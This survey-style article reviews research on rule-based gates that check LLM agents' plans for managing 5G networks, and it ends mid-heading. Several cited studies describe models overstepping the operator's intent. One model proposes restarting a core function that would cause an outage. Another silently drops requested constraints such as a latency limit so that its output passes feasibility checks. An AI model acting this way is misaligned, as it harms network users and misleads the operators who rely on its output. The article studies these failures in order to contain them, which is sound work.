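# Neuro-symbolic guardrails for language-model agents in intent-based network management

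## Networks run by intent and the agents that propose changes

In intent-based network management, the operator states what the network should achieve and software works out the necessary changes. Researchers and equipment vendors now give part of that work to agents, which are large language models that read the operator's request and data about the network, then propose actions through software tools. An agent can propose a wrong change, and a wrong change to a mobile network can cut off many people at once. One response is a neuro-symbolic guardrail, which combines a learned model with explicit rules. The model writes a plan, and a separate program checks it before anything reaches the network, rejecting it if it breaks a rule.

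### The parts of a 5G network

Much of this work concerns 5G mobile networks. A phone connects by radio to a base station, or gNB. The base station connects to the core network, a set of programs running on ordinary servers. In the core, the access and mobility management function (AMF) registers each device and tracks it as it moves. The session management function (SMF) sets up a data session when a device requests one and picks a user-plane function (UPF) to carry the traffic. The UPF forwards packets between the base station and the internet. This traffic does not pass through the AMF or the SMF, which handle signalling. The AMF has no direct link to the UPF, so it passes session requests to the SMF, which instructs the UPF. 3GPP, the body that standardises mobile networks, specifies which functions may connect and over which interface.

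An operator can divide one physical network into slices, logical networks that share equipment but have their own service guarantees. A factory might pay for a slice with a guaranteed delay under 10 milliseconds, while a video service on the same base stations gets high throughput but no delay guarantee. A service-level agreement (SLA) records each customer's guarantees. Because slices share equipment, a change that improves service for one customer can degrade it for another.

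The control loops in such a network run at very different speeds. Inside the base station, a scheduler decides about every millisecond which device may transmit. O-RAN, a set of open specifications that divide the radio network into components with standard interfaces, puts a "near-real-time" controller above the scheduler, with a loop that usually takes 10 milliseconds to a second. Everything slower belongs to the management layer, where operators take seconds to minutes to create slices, add server capacity and change the topology.

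Language models suit the management layer partly because it can tolerate their slow responses. Vijay and Ethiraj (2025), in *Graph-Symbolic Policy Enforcement and Control (G-SPEC)*, describe a telecom language model whose plans must pass a check against a graph of the network and a set of rules in SHACL, a standard language for constraints on graph data. They intend it only for the management layer, where just starting a new program on a server cluster takes 15 to 45 seconds. GPT-4 took about two seconds per answer in their tests, enough time for a radio scheduler to make about two thousand decisions. They also give the near-real-time controller's response time as under 10 milliseconds, which is the usual figure for the tier beneath it, but this error does not affect their argument.

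Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* that a deterministic controller is the safer choice wherever delay is critical, because engineers can put bounds on its timing and stability. *Type-Safe Decision Frameworks for Agentic 5G Control* (2026) describes a design called Algent that divides the work this way. The agent reasons in the slow layer and hands down policies in a fixed format, and a deterministic component merges and executes them in the faster layer.

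### What counts as an intent

*Intent-Based Networking* (RFC 9315; Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022) provides the definition of intent that this field relies on. It is an informational document from the Internet Research Task Force, not a standard. Under this definition, intent is a set of goals and outcomes "defined in a declarative manner without specifying how to achieve or implement them". For example, keeping one region's traffic out of another region, unless it is going there, is an intent. Setting up a tunnel from A to B over path P is not, because the operator has already chosen the path. An instruction to raise an alert when the load on a link passes a threshold is not an intent either, because it is a rule that specifies what the system should do when something happens, without stating the desired result.

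Clemm and colleagues divide the life of an intent into fulfilment and assurance. Fulfilment begins with ingestion, when the system obtains the intent from the operator and prompts them to clarify anything vague or missing, which they expect to take several rounds. Translation then turns the intent into a course of action, and orchestration (which other writers call activation) carries out the configuration steps across the network. Assurance starts once the change is in place. The system monitors the network, compares its behaviour with the intent, corrects it where necessary and reports back. Assurance has no natural end, because a network that once met the intent may stop meeting it after a series of unrelated changes, a problem Clemm and colleagues call intent drift.

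This life cycle has two loops. In the outer loop, the operator sees the results and adjusts the intent. In the inner loop, software observes the network, detects drift and reconfigures the network without human involvement. A language model can help with ingestion, and it can do the translation, during which it writes the plan, the ordered list of actions for one intent. Downstream software needs the intent in a structured form, and the telecom industry has a standard vocabulary for that, the TM Forum Intent Ontology.

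In their section on security, Clemm and colleagues warn that ambiguous statements combined with heavy automation can amplify an error. They call for ways to detect harmful behaviour, contain it and fall back to a safe state. Language models now need similar safeguards, though Clemm and colleagues were not writing about them.

### One request, and how a plan can go wrong

If an operator types "restore the slice's guaranteed latency", the agent has to find out what the slice runs on and what has changed recently. *Enhancing Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom using Dynamic Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives an example of what a model might read about a slice with a problem: the base stations that serve it, the throughput of one of them, a reassignment of radio spectrum on another at 03:15, an antenna fault from the previous year, and some pages of a vendor's troubleshooting manual. The model's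 answer identifies the spectrum change as the cause and proposes reversing it, tilting an antenna by 1.5 degrees, and giving a UPF 20% more processor capacity.

Soliman, Refaey and colleagues (2026), in *IntAgent*, built an agent that also carries out changes, and tested it on a network with ten simulated devices. They asked it to raise the data rate of a "streaming" slice by 20% between 4:27 and 4:30 on weekday afternoons. This request is hardly an intent under RFC 9315, because it specifies both the change and its exact timing. The model, a Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, planned to look up the slice's configuration, check that the increase was feasible, compute the new rate, schedule the update and verify the result, and the plan worked. They also report that the model regularly hallucinated, or presented false content as fact, and they suspect its small size was the cause.

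Their design requires human approval before any action that could affect the network, but the published pseudocode runs the tool first and then checks the result for a safety violation. This order is harmless when the tool only reads a database, but when the tool changes a network, the check comes too late to prevent the violation.

For the latency request, a plan might send the slice's traffic to a base station that no longer exists. In Vijay and Ethiraj's tests, the agent correctly diagnosed congestion but then named a base station that was no longer in service, where the traffic would have been lost. A plan might also connect an AMF directly to a UPF. The command is syntactically valid, but 3GPP's architecture forbids the link. A program that checks plans against a current inventory and a list of permitted connections catches both mistakes.

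A harmful plan is harder to catch when every element in it exists and every connection is legal. Vijay and Ethiraj added artificial delay to a slice and gave GPT-4, which had no extra telecom training, the intent "Restore Slice SLA". It suggested restarting the AMF to clear stale connections. Operators sometimes restart AMFs, and doing so creates no forbidden link, but at peak load the restart would have caused a network-wide outage.

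Their guarded system moved the slice to a path through a second UPF instead. This does not show that a gate stopped the restart, because the guarded system uses a different model, which proposed the new path itself. The check only confirmed that the path had enough capacity and that the UPF was active. A gate would have refused the restart only if someone had written a rule that covers it.

### A model's judgement or a rule

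A guardrail is any mechanism outside the model that limits what its output can do. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes neural guardrails from symbolic ones. A neural guardrail uses another model to judge whether a proposed action looks safe, while a symbolic guardrail checks the action against a rule, such as one requiring the base station to be in the inventory.

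Neural guardrails and better models both reduce the number of bad actions. On τ²-Bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, Hong and colleagues found that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a security or safety requirement from 52% to 20%. Both models are now old, and current ones may well do better. But a good record is only evidence of how a model usually behaves, and an operator wants to know that certain actions cannot happen at all. Code can guarantee that for the actions its rules cover. Hong and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that could cancel a flight the passenger had already taken. The developers had prohibited this in the prompt, where the model could overlook it, when they could have blocked it in the cancellation tool.

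It is less clear how much rules can cover. Hong and colleagues judged that rules could enforce 74% of the requirements in three benchmarks, nearly all of them with simple checks. The remaining quarter would depend on somebody's judgement. None of the benchmarks is about network management, so the figure is at best a hint of what rules could cover there. Hong and colleagues also warn about systems in which a language model writes the rules and a program enforces them. These systems look symbolic but carry no guarantee, because the program will enforce a mistaken rule as strictly as a correct one.

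A neuro-symbolic design uses the model to propose changes and rules to decide on them. ATIS, a North American telecom standards organisation, published a reference architecture of this kind in *NESY* (2026). It checks candidate actions against explicit policies and leaves the existing controllers in place.

Zhang and colleagues describe the surrounding process in more detail. Their central distinction is between generating a proposal and having the authority to commit it to the network. A change passes through these stages:

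1. The operator states an intent, and the system gathers evidence: topology, logs, configuration, trouble tickets.
2. The model writes a plan in a form that a program can check.
3. A gate, the deterministic component that accepts or refuses plans, tests the format, the policies and the invariants (conditions that must always hold). It may also try the plan in a simulator.
4. A person or an established authorisation process approves the plan.
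5. Existing controllers apply it, a part at a time where that makes sense.
6. The system monitors the outcome and rolls the change back if it goes badly.
7. A record links the request to the evidence, the checks, the approval and the result.

A plan that fails at the gate goes back to the model with the reasons it failed. This feedback may help considerably. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, agents under symbolic rules completed at least as many tasks as agents without them, possibly because a refusal prompts the model to try a safer approach.

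### How far operators let models act

TM Forum, the telecom industry's main association for this work, grades network autonomy from Level 0 to Level 5. Operators averaged 1.9 in *Navigating autonomous networks*, a survey by the IBM Institute for Business Value with TM Forum, and 6% reported Level 4. In NVIDIA's 2026 *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom*, 88% of organisations placed themselves between Levels 1 and 3. These are self-assessments, and the companies that collected them sell AI. The levels are also a poor measure of language-model use, because an operator can automate a great deal with scripts and conventional controllers. Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* describes the automation as real but uneven, and held back by legacy systems.

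Other surveys address trust more directly. In RADCOM's *HR AIOps Network Operator Survey* (2025), 55% of operators said they simulate AI-triggered changes on a digital twin, a software replica of the network, before making them. In a poll of 260 people in the industry, reported in Le Maistre's *Telcos & AI Report* (2026), 57.5% thought that nobody had properly addressed the complexities of agentic AI in telecom networks.

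The research literature shows the same caution. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, reviewed work up to August 2026 and arranged it on a ladder of autonomy. They write each rung *k* as a triple,

A_k = (T_k^read, T_k^write, G_k),

where the first two entries are the tools with which the agent may read and change things, and the third is the set of gates it cannot bypass. The notation is useful because it ties authority to permissions, and leaves the cleverness of the model out of it. They found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose. It gets much thinner as agents approach configuration changes.

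Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that the evidence does not yet support giving language models direct, end-to-end authority over live networks. Some systems are in production, though. NetAssistant answers engineers' questions by running predefined diagnostic workflows, and BiAn ranks the devices most likely to have caused a failure in Alibaba's cloud. Both leave the repair to people and serve data centres or clouds rather than mobile networks. Confucius goes further by turning requests into sequences of existing procedures, with verification before any step that may change the network. It has run for two years with more than 60 applications. Designs in which the model writes an objective and a conventional solver or controller does the rest are mostly still research prototypes.

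Operators' own statements fit this picture. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) reports that they deploy agents to analyse data, find faults and recommend actions, and that execution without humans remains a longer-term ambition. In RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026), Philippe Ensarguet of Orange describes a path in which agents first assist people, then recommend actions, then act within defined boundaries, earning trust at each step. T-Mobile is pursuing autonomy around customer outcomes rather than full autonomy in every network domain, according to Fierce Network's *Telco automation and autonomy are not the same thing* (2026). In Fierce Network's *NGMN*, two project leads at NGMN, an alliance of mobile operators, say that running several agents on a live network requires provable agent identities and minimal permissions, though a trial with a single agent does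 not. They did not know how many operators had reached that stage.

Nokia's Oguz Sunay says in Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks* that "the operator's policy must govern the outcome," and Akhil Gokul of Ericsson and Arjun Nanjundappa, an engineer at Samsung, take much the same view. How to apply this in practice is less settled. Nanjundappa suggests limiting an agent to actions such as modifying one particular slice or restarting a cloud-native network function, to contain the effects of a bad step. In a modern 5G core, however, the AMF is a cloud-native network function, so permission to restart such functions would have allowed the AMF restart that GPT-4 proposed in the latency test, and the resulting outage.

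## Checking the intent that the model writes

An operator might ask for "cloud gaming with latency at most 10 ms". If the language model misreads this request while translating it into structured form, every later check measures the plan against the wrong goal.

### From a sentence to a formal intent

The TM Forum Intent Ontology (TIO) expresses such requests in RDF, a data format that represents each fact as a triple of subject, property and value. An ontology lists the kinds of things that may appear in the data and the properties that may connect them. Version 3.6.0 of TIO has 87 classes, 109 properties and 72 functions in 15 modules.

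A TIO intent is a container for one or more expectations, each of which specifies a requirement. A delivery expectation requires a type of service, a property expectation sets limits on its quality, and a reporting expectation requires monitoring. Each expectation in the gaming request has a target, the thing it applies to. The limits are conditions, such as "latency at most 10 ms". The listing below adapts a video-service example from *TIO-SHACL*, by Martins, Mokrushin and Orlic (2026) of Ericsson Research.

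```
dim:Latency a met:Metric ;
    rdfs:range quan:Quantity .

ex:GamingIntent a icm:Intent ;
    log:allOf ( ex:Delivery ex:LowLatency ) .

ex:Delivery a icm:DeliveryExpectation ;
    icm:target ex:GamingService ;
    icm:deliveryType cfss:CloudGaming .

ex:LowLatency a icm:PropertyExpectation ;
    icm:target ex:GamingService ;
    log:allOf ( ex:LatencyLimit ) .

ex:GamingService a icm:Target ;
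    icm:chooseFrom [ set:resourcesOfType ( cfss:CloudGaming ) ] .

ex:LatencyLimit a log:Condition ;
    quan:atMost ( [ met:lastValue ( dim:Latency ) ]
                  "10ms"^^quan:quantity ) .
```

The prefix before each colon shows where a term comes from, and `a` means "is a". The first two lines declare latency as a metric whose values are quantities. The intent then requires both of its expectations to hold: the network must deliver a cloud gaming service, and that service must meet the latency limit.

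The function `lastValue` fetches the most recent measurement, so this formal version requires the latest reading to be at most 10 ms. A formal version has to specify how delay is measured, but the operator's sentence didn't, and the operator may have meant an average or a delay that 99% of packets stay under.

### Mistakes that a structural check finds

TIO-SHACL is a set of SHACL rules that check whether an intent uses this vocabulary correctly. Each rule, called a shape, selects certain nodes in the RDF data and sets conditions they must meet. Without these checks, many errors would go unnoticed because RDF is very permissive.

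Suppose the model omits the first two lines of the listing. The file is still legal RDF, but `dim:Latency` is now an undeclared name, which causes two violations. The checker reports that `lastValue` expects a metric. It also reports that `atMost` expects a quantity, because it cannot infer what `lastValue` returns without the declaration.

A model might also put the latency condition directly into the intent without an expectation around it, which would leave the limit without a target. TIO-SHACL rejects this because conditions are not among the types an intent may combine. The error message includes a recommendation to wrap the condition in a property expectation, which helps both a person and a model that has to correct its own output.

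Spelling mistakes are harder to notice. RDF lets anyone introduce a new property, so `icm:taget`, a misspelling of `icm:target`, is valid but has no defined meaning, and the expectation loses its target without raising an error. TIO-SHACL flags any property that uses one of TIO's prefixes but does not appear in the ontology.

The full set has 56 node shapes, which constrain whole nodes, and 69 property shapes, which constrain the values of particular properties. Martins and colleagues tested it on 133 small files, 67 valid and 66 with deliberate errors, and every file produced the expected result. But they had refined the shapes against this collection as it grew. The perfect score is good evidence that the shapes do what their developers intended, but it doesn't measure the error rate on intents the developers had not seen. AI coding assistants helped write both the shapes and the tests,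 which the researchers then reviewed. Hong and colleagues' concern about rules written by models applies here, although anyone can inspect the public code.

None of these rules concerns what the operator said. If the listing had "100ms" in place of "10ms", it would still pass.

### From a valid intent to a service

*Intent-Driven 6G Service Orchestration* (Martins, Mokrushin and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that a larger Ericsson team built around these shapes. The pipeline relies on a two-level catalogue. Customer-facing services are what a customer orders, and resource-facing services are the slices, computing pools and transport links that support them. The catalogue gives the range of quality that each customer-facing service can deliver. For example, "Pro Gaming" offers a latency of 5 to 10 ms, and "Casual Gaming" offers 50 to 100 ms.

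The pipeline first searches the catalogue for services that resemble the request and looks up which metrics they define. It then adds those metrics to the model's prompt, with an instruction to set limits only on them. Martins and colleagues call this step grounding.

The model then writes the intent in RDF, and TIO-SHACL checks it. If the check fails, the pipeline sends the violation report back to the model along with some valid patterns, and the model tries again. The model gets up to five attempts.

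Once the intent passes, the pipeline extracts its requirements as a set R. Each requirement consists of a metric, an operator, a value and a unit, so the gaming request yields (latency, at most, 10, ms). The pipeline then looks for the cheapest service profile that meets all of them:

p* = arg min cost(p) over p in P, such that for every r in R some c in C(p) satisfies r.

Here P is the set of customer-facing profiles and C(p) is the set of capabilities that profile p offers. The same search checks feasibility and selects a profile. Pro Gaming satisfies the 10 ms limit, but Casual Gaming does not. If no profile satisfies every requirement, the pipeline stops and reports that the request is infeasible. It does not prompt the model to rewrite the intent. This is reasonable when the operator requested something impossible, but less so when the model wrote 1 ms by mistake.

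In the last step, the pipeline looks for a cheap set of resource profiles that covers everything Pro Gaming needs: a low-latency slice, computing capacity near the user and a transport link. The pipeline passes the result to other software and does not configure any equipment itself.

In this design, "feasible" means only that the catalogue contains a suitable profile, whether or not the network currently has capacity for another customer.

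### What the 930 runs showed

Martins and colleagues tested three sizes each of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, all now old models, and ran every input five times on each. In the structured mode, a program supplies the service and its requirements, and the model only has to write them as RDF. In the text mode, the model starts from a sentence. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Test | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | All models |
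|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, customer services | 84 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Structured, resources | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Text, ordinary | 52 | 100 | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Text, "adversarial" | 60 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 87 |
| Text, infeasible | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The stated total of 930 runs is hard to reconcile with the published breakdown, which lists seven groups adding up to 990 and gives no separate success rates for two of them (structured versions of the adversarial and infeasible tests). The five groups in the table would add up to 930 if the first had 300 runs instead of the 150 listed in the breakdown. That would also explain GPT-5-nano's 98%, which is impossible with 25 runs.

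The most reassuring result is that every infeasible request was rejected, but it rests on only three different prompts (90 runs divided by six models and five repetitions). One of them asked for a video conference with at least 5,000 participants. Martins and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where output varies least, so the repetitions add little evidence. A system that refuses too much would also score 100% on this test. GPT-4.1-nano rejected every infeasible request, but only 52% of its runs on feasible requests passed the feasibility check.

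The "adversarial" prompts are meant to mention qualities that the catalogue does not model. For example, one requests premium gaming with "ultra-low latency and high frame rate", but the catalogue has no entry for frame rate. The label is misleading, because the tests involve no attacker. Judging by the run counts, there were only four of these prompts, and two of them used only modelled metrics.

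During development, models kept inventing a formal constraint for frame rate. Martins and colleagues therefore compared runs with and without the list of available metrics in the prompt. With the list, success on the adversarial prompts rose from 61% to 87%. GPT-5-mini improved the most, from 50% to 95%, while GPT-5 went from 80% to 95%. Martins and colleagues conclude that telling a model which metrics exist helps more than using a larger model. This is plausible, and the list is easy to add, but four prompts are not much evidence for a general conclusion.

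The definition of success also matters. The operator asked for a high frame rate, and the correct output under these rules is an intent that leaves it out. Islam and Calheiros (2026) instead treat a request for an unsupported metric as invalid. In their test set for *Intent Engine*, a system that translates requests about where to run a service, the correct response to such a request is to produce no intent. Refusing is safer if nobody tells the operator what the system dropped.

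### Well-formed, feasible and wrong

Martins and colleagues report that when an adversarial prompt mentioned ultra-low latency next to frame rate, GPT-5 sometimes dropped both to avoid an infeasible intent, even though the catalogue models latency. An intent without a latency limit is well-formed and easier to satisfy than the one the operator wanted, so the omission doesn't cause either the structural check or the feasibility check to reject it.

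The scoring does not reliably catch this either. A run succeeds if the intent passes both checks and the pipeline selects the right service. For prompts that give only numerical limits, any service in the right family counts as correct. On the adversarial prompts, GPT-5 succeeded in 95% of runs (19 of 20, from four prompts repeated five times each), but its constraint recall, the share of the operator's constraints that appeared in the result, was 75%. If the recall figure is an average over those 20 runs, at least four of the successful runs lost at least one constraint.

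The published results for each phase do not show which runs these were. The figures could reflect a single prompt on which GPT-5 dropped everything all five times, or losses spread across several prompts. There is also an inconsistency, because the phase results count only 75% of the GPT-5 runs as "valid RDF", although a successful run must produce valid RDF by definition. The two measurements must differ in a way that Martins and colleagues do not explain.

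They identify constraint extraction as the main bottleneck and regard writing RDF as largely solved, but the phase results do not clearly separate the two. The pipeline extracts constraints from the RDF that the model wrote, so a missing constraint may have been left out when the model wrote the RDF. For GPT-4.1-nano on ordinary requests, every score after the catalogue search is between 48% and 52%, which makes it difficult to tell at which step the errors began. The results do support the conclusion that the models have more difficulty stating the right requirements than finding the right kind of service.

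*Intent Engine* supports the same conclusion with a larger test set of 716 requests. The system restricts the model to a fixed schema, looks up values in monitoring data and validates the output. Compared with a plain prompt to the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, this cut the share of answers with invented constraints from 30% to 0.8% and the share with structural errors from 10% to 0.4%. The share with wrong or missing values fell much less, from 20% to 7.7%. Some of these value errors are harmless, since only 2.1% of the resulting placements failed. But an error of one character can change what a command does. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (Alsamarneh and Alhussein, 2026) gives the example of two switch commands that are identical except that one ends in "mac-limit 10" and the other in "mac-limit 1". The first admits ten devices on a port and the second admits one, but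 a syntax checker accepts both.

Vague or contradictory requests are a particular problem because models tend to turn them into requirements anyway. In *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?*, Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury (2026) gave ten small open models the same 716 requests. The models should have refused 195 of them, which were ambiguous, contradictory, malformed or unsupported. Across all models and prompts, 3,351 of the 7,800 answers to these 195 requests contained requirements. Most often, the model kept the part it could read, such as "on the edge", and silently dropped the rest. In 363 answers to contradictory requests, the model included both of the conflicting requirements.

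Results varied widely around the average. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning in the prompt, the best model refused 191 of the 195 requests. Intent Engine refused 192. These requests were short single lines, but operators do not always write that way. Ahmed and colleagues rewrote each one in three ways: with chatty context around it, with its parts reordered, and as a hurried list with typing errors. They tested the rewritten requests on the two strongest model families, and refusals of invalid requests fell in 15 of 16 configurations, by up to 18.8 percentage points. Reordering and hurried lists hid contradictions, while chatty context made broken fragments look like normal requests.

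Ordinary code can catch some of these errors. If an operator asks for the node with the lowest memory use, a program can look up that value and compare it with what the model wrote. It can also detect contradictory limits, such as a value that must be both below 40% and above 80%. Ahmed and colleagues recommend such checks. But if the intent no longer contains a latency limit, a program can recover it only from the operator's words.

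### Comparing the intent with the request

*Contract-based Agentic Intent Framework for Network Slicing in O-RAN* (Bimo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, CAIF, that makes this comparison with a second model. One model reads the conversation with the operator and fills in a structured intent. A larger model, the evaluator, compares the result with the whole conversation and looks for missing fields, inconsistencies and invented content. If it finds a problem, the first model corrects only the faulty parts. The system then issues a contract that names the slice, the expected change, the target value and the control mechanism, and links to a baseline policy.

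A separate program converts percentages into absolute figures. In one test on a simulated radio network, the operator asked to "decrease downlink throughput by 20% in 5 minutes", and the program calculated a target of 18 Mbps from the current rate of about 22 Mbps. It also compares each target with past performance under similar radio conditions and accepts only achievable ones. This tests feasibility more realistically than a catalogue entry does, because it uses measurements from the network.

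CAIF translated 499 of 500 generated requests correctly, compared with 484 for a single model whose output went straight to the network. Some of the single model's 16 errors were well-formed policies that did not match the request. The others were formatting errors, which a schema check alone would have caught. Bimo and colleagues do not say how many errors were of each kind, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the evaluator's comparison of meanings.

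Bimo and colleagues present the contract as a deterministic guardrail, which may be accurate for the schema and the feasibility check. But a language model judges whether the contract matches the request, and it runs at temperature 0.6, so its answers can vary. That part is a neural guardrail in the terms of the previous section.

An audit can also check only what the contract can express. "In 5 minutes" could mean after five minutes, within five minutes or for five minutes. In the test, the system started adjusting the slice as soon as it received the policy. The contract's mandatory fields do not include a time, so a reader would not notice if the operator had meant something else.

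In *NetInspector*, Zhang, Hu and Gu (2026) tested whether fine-tuned models could tell when a new request violates an existing security policy. The models missed 35% to 48% of the violations, mainly because they lacked facts about the network, such as which groups belong to which larger groups. Requiring the model to look up these facts before deciding cut the miss rate by more than 30 percentage points. CAIF's evaluator has an easier task, since it mostly compares one text with another, but an operator should not assume that a model that does this well can also tell whether a request is safe.

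*Aura-Translation*, a system by Al Haj, Alameddine and Assi for security settings in O-RAN, uses a smaller, more specialised model for the comparison. A language model first reduces the request to an interface, a security control and any conditions. A template turns these back into a sentence such as "Ensure confidentiality is applied at E2", where E2 is an O-RAN interface. A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scores whether the new sentence follows from the original request. A low score sends the request back for one more attempt. On 1,800 generated requests, this check and retry raised the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 94.6% to 96.2% with the best of three models.

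The method tests only whether the reconstruction follows from the original request, so it catches additions and contradictions better than omissions, which are the errors that matter here. In principle, an answer that drops half the request can still pass, because "Ensure confidentiality at A1" follows from "Ensure confidentiality at A1 and integrity at E2". To catch a dropped constraint, the system would also have to test whether the original follows from the reconstruction. Al Haj and colleagues acknowledge a different risk, that a badly chosen threshold could let through a "valid but unintended security policy".

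Because operators know best what they meant, some systems ask them to check the intent that the model writes. *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents* (2025) describes one that shows network engineers the model's structured interpretation of their request and asks them to correct it before it generates any access rules. This works only if people can read what they are approving. Few operators would spot a missing latency limit in a page of RDF, particularly if they approve dozens of intents a day.

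Operators can answer more easily when they choose between concrete outcomes. In *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*, Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) present a prototype that offers such choices for ordered lists of rules, where the first matching rule decides what happens to a packet or a route. Even a clear new rule can have different effects depending on where it goes in the list. The tool finds a packet or route that would be handled differently if the rule were in one position rather than another, shows the operator both results and asks which is right. Each answer eliminates half of the remaining positions, so the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of overlapping rules.

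Conflicting overlaps between rules are common enough to justify the effort. Mondal and colleagues examined 11,088 access lists on a university network and found such overlaps in 37.7% of them, or about 18.6% after excluding cases where one rule is a special case of another. They call their tool a toy demonstration, and so far it can place a new rule only at the top or bottom of a list.

Operators will tire of a system that asks about everything, so it needs some way to tell which requests are doubtful. Alsamarneh and Alhussein propose to have the model translate the same request K times and measure how much the answers differ:

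U = −Σ p(c) log p(c) / log K,

where p(c) is the share of the K answers that are the configuration c. U is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they all differ. They tested this with a small model fine-tuned on commands for one type of switch. Higher uncertainty did tend to indicate riskier translations, and the model's word-by-word uncertainty gave some indication of whether the request was missing a value or described the task unclearly. A system could use that to ask a specific question.

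The scores were poorly calibrated, though, especially when the model had little context. With no context, only about 20% of its commands matched the reference. U measures disagreement among the answers, so if the model misreads a request the same way all thirty times, U is 0 and the operator never gets a question.

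## The network knowledge graph

A network knowledge graph is a database that stores facts about a network as elements and the relations between them. A gate needs these facts to evaluate a plan, because even an accurate intent describes only what the operator wants. For example, if a plan moves a slice to a second UPF, the gate must check whether that UPF exists, whether it is running and how much capacity the path to it has.

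### Nodes, links and 3GPP's classes

Vijay and Ethiraj define the graph at a given time as G = (V, E), where V is the set of network functions, such as AMFs and UPFs, and the edges are

E = {(v_i, v_j, t, c) : v_i, v_j in V, t an integer, c in C}.

Each edge joins two functions and has a timestamp t and an interface type c from the set C of valid types. For example, the edge (gNB-1, UPF-1, t, N3) records a link between a base station and a UPF over the 3GPP N3 interface.

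The graph's definition gives nodes no properties, although the rules need a function's status, a slice's bandwidth and the time of the last update. It also leaves out slices, because V contains only network functions.

They model the node types on 3GPP's classes so that other management software can recognise them, but wrongly cite TS 28.623 as the source of the class AMFFunction. 3GPP's *TS 28.623 V19.6.0* (2025) covers generic classes such as a managed element or a subnetwork, and refers to files from TS 28.541 for the 5G core. AMFFunction, SMFFunction and UPFFunction are in 3GPP's *5.3 Class definitions*, a chapter of TS 28.541, and inherit from ManagedFunction, a generic class defined in TS 28.622. The error doesn't affect the argument, but an engineer who built a schema from TS 28.623 alone would have no class for an AMF.

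3GPP also represents links differently, with an object for each endpoint of an interface. Each object has a local and a remote address, both optional. Software that builds a graph has to pair the endpoints to get an edge, which may not be possible if an address is missing.

### A small example network

The triples below describe a network small enough to check by hand, with one AMF, one SMF, two UPFs, one base station and two slices of 60 Mbps each.

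```
ex:AMF-1 a ex:AMFFunction ;
    ex:status ex:ACTIVE ;
    ex:connectedTo ex:gNB-1 , ex:SMF-1 .     # N2, N11

ex:SMF-1 a ex:SMFFunction ;
    ex:status ex:ACTIVE ;
    ex:connectedTo ex:UPF-1 , ex:UPF-2 .     # N4, N4

ex:gNB-1 a ex:GNBFunction ;
    ex:status ex:ACTIVE ;
    ex:connectedTo ex:UPF-1 , ex:UPF-2 .     # N3, N3

ex:UPF-1 a ex:UPFFunction ; ex:status ex:ACTIVE .

ex:UPF-2 a ex:UPFFunction ; ex:status ex:ACTIVE ;
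    ex:lastUpdated "2026-12-05T09:00:00Z"^^xsd:dateTime .

ex:PathB a ex:TransportPath ;
    ex:from ex:gNB-1 ; ex:to ex:UPF-2 ;
    ex:capacityMbps 100 .

ex:S1 a ex:NetworkSlice ;
    ex:allocatedBandwidth 60 ; ex:servedBy ex:UPF-1 .

ex:S2 a ex:NetworkSlice ;
    ex:allocatedBandwidth 60 ; ex:servedBy ex:UPF-1 .
```

The comment after each `#` names the interface for human readers, and software ignores it. A graph that needs the interface type as data could use a separate property for each interface. In a real graph, every element would have an update time, not just UPF-2.

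Both slices currently run through UPF-1. A plan to move S1 to path B would change S1's `servedBy` value to UPF-2 and add the triple `ex:S1 ex:usesPath ex:PathB`. Path B can carry either slice but not both, since together they need 120 Mbps.

### Where the facts come from

Some of these facts change rarely and others change by the second. *Optical Network Digital Twin* (2026) separates relatively static information, such as topology and inventory, from operational data such as telemetry (measurements the equipment reports) and alarms. The facts also come in different formats. Mabadeje (2025), in *Multi-Agent AI and Network Knowledge Graphs for Change Management and Network Testing*, describes how a team at Cisco had to combine telemetry streams with configuration files from several vendors' firewalls, switches and routers.

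*Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pipeline in a system from Cisco and Swisscom that tests network changes. The data sources include network devices, controllers and analysis tools that compute routes from configuration files. An adapter for each source cleans the data and converts them to OpenConfig, a vendor-neutral data model. A second program then builds the graph's nodes and edges. Aether keeps a snapshot of the production network and builds another from the proposed configuration, so its tools can compare the two.

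The harder problem is that each source names things differently. Martins, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Network Management*, generated data for a synthetic 5G network in the formats of real management systems. An alarm and a topology record might contain the same identifier for a radio cell, but no published schema declares that both describe the same cell. Of the 18 correspondences between systems in the data, 12 were unstated, and software could derive none of those 12 from the schemas. Martins and colleagues had to write rules by hand, such as one stating that two objects with the same 3GPP name are the same object. Their software then merges the nodes for those objects.

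A gate depends on this merging. Suppose the same path is named `ex:PathB` in the inventory and `ex:Link17` in the controller. If the graph attaches S1 to one name and S2 to the other, it shows two paths carrying 60 Mbps each. Both pass a check against a 100 Mbps limit, even though the real path carries 120 Mbps.

The graph also has to track changes in the network. Aether reads in telemetry periodically. 3GPP specifies subscriptions that notify software when a function's operational or administrative state changes, so it doesn't have to wait for the next reading. Vijay and Ethiraj also update the graph after each action, but their algorithm records the action's simulated effect rather than a measurement. If the equipment failed to apply the command, the graph would record a change that never happened. The loop in *Optical Network Digital Twin* seems safer because it updates the model after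 telemetry has measured the result.

### From a property graph to RDF

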